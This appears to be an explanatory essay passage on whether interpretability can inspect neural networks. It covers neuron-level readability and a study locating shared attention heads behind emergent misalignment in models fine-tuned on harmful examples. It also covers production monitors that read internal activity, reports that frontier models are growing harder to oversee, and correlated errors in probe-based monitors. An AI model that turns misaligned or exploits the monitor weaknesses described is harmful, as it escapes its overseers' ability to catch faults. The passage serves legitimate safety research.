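Training may have mixed the jobs inside a network, and an engineer could check for this using *interpretability*, the study of what the internal parts of a neural network do. Researchers in the field have generally held that a single neuron mixes unrelated concepts, so reading neurons one at a time reveals little. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire disputes this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), estimating that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job if a neuron's positive and negative activity are counted separately. Anthropic researchers independently found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

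This result is better than most engineers would have expected, but a neuron with one main function still lacks much of what made Brooks's modules useful. Brooks could run level 0 alone to see whether the robot avoided the furniture, but nobody can learn anything about what a network will do by running one neuron alone. The unreadable tenth of a million-neuron network would be 100,000 neurons. Readable parts also don't make the whole predictable. Branicky's two modules can be written in two lines, yet their combination was unstable.

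Groups of parts may be more informative than single ones. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) examined models fine-tuned separately on different harmful examples. It identified three *attention heads*, components that carry information between positions in a text, at the same places in each model. Activity copied from one model could partly substitute for activity in another. An inspector might therefore know where to look for this kind of fault, but because the substitution was only partial, some of the mechanism may differ between models.

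Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has found it difficult to give a complete account of a model's mechanisms, and will concentrate on safety work that can produce results within 18 months. The team has had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic now runs monitors based on these tools in production. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

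Two models could give the same wrong answer for different internal reasons, so Gorbett and colleagues used 15 open models to test whether a monitor that reads internal activity avoids the problem of shared errors. Errors were no less correlated when they used probes of this activity (0.28) than when they used the models' written answers (0.25). The share of false claims that both models in a pair accepted did fall with probes, from 13.3% to 9.1%, but only because the probes were more accurate.

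They also trained a detector to find the errors among claims that both models had accepted. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.82 on the kinds of claim it had trained on and about 0.65 on new kinds. A supervisor is useful mostly in situations that nobody foresaw, so the lower score better indicates how much such a detector would help a robot.
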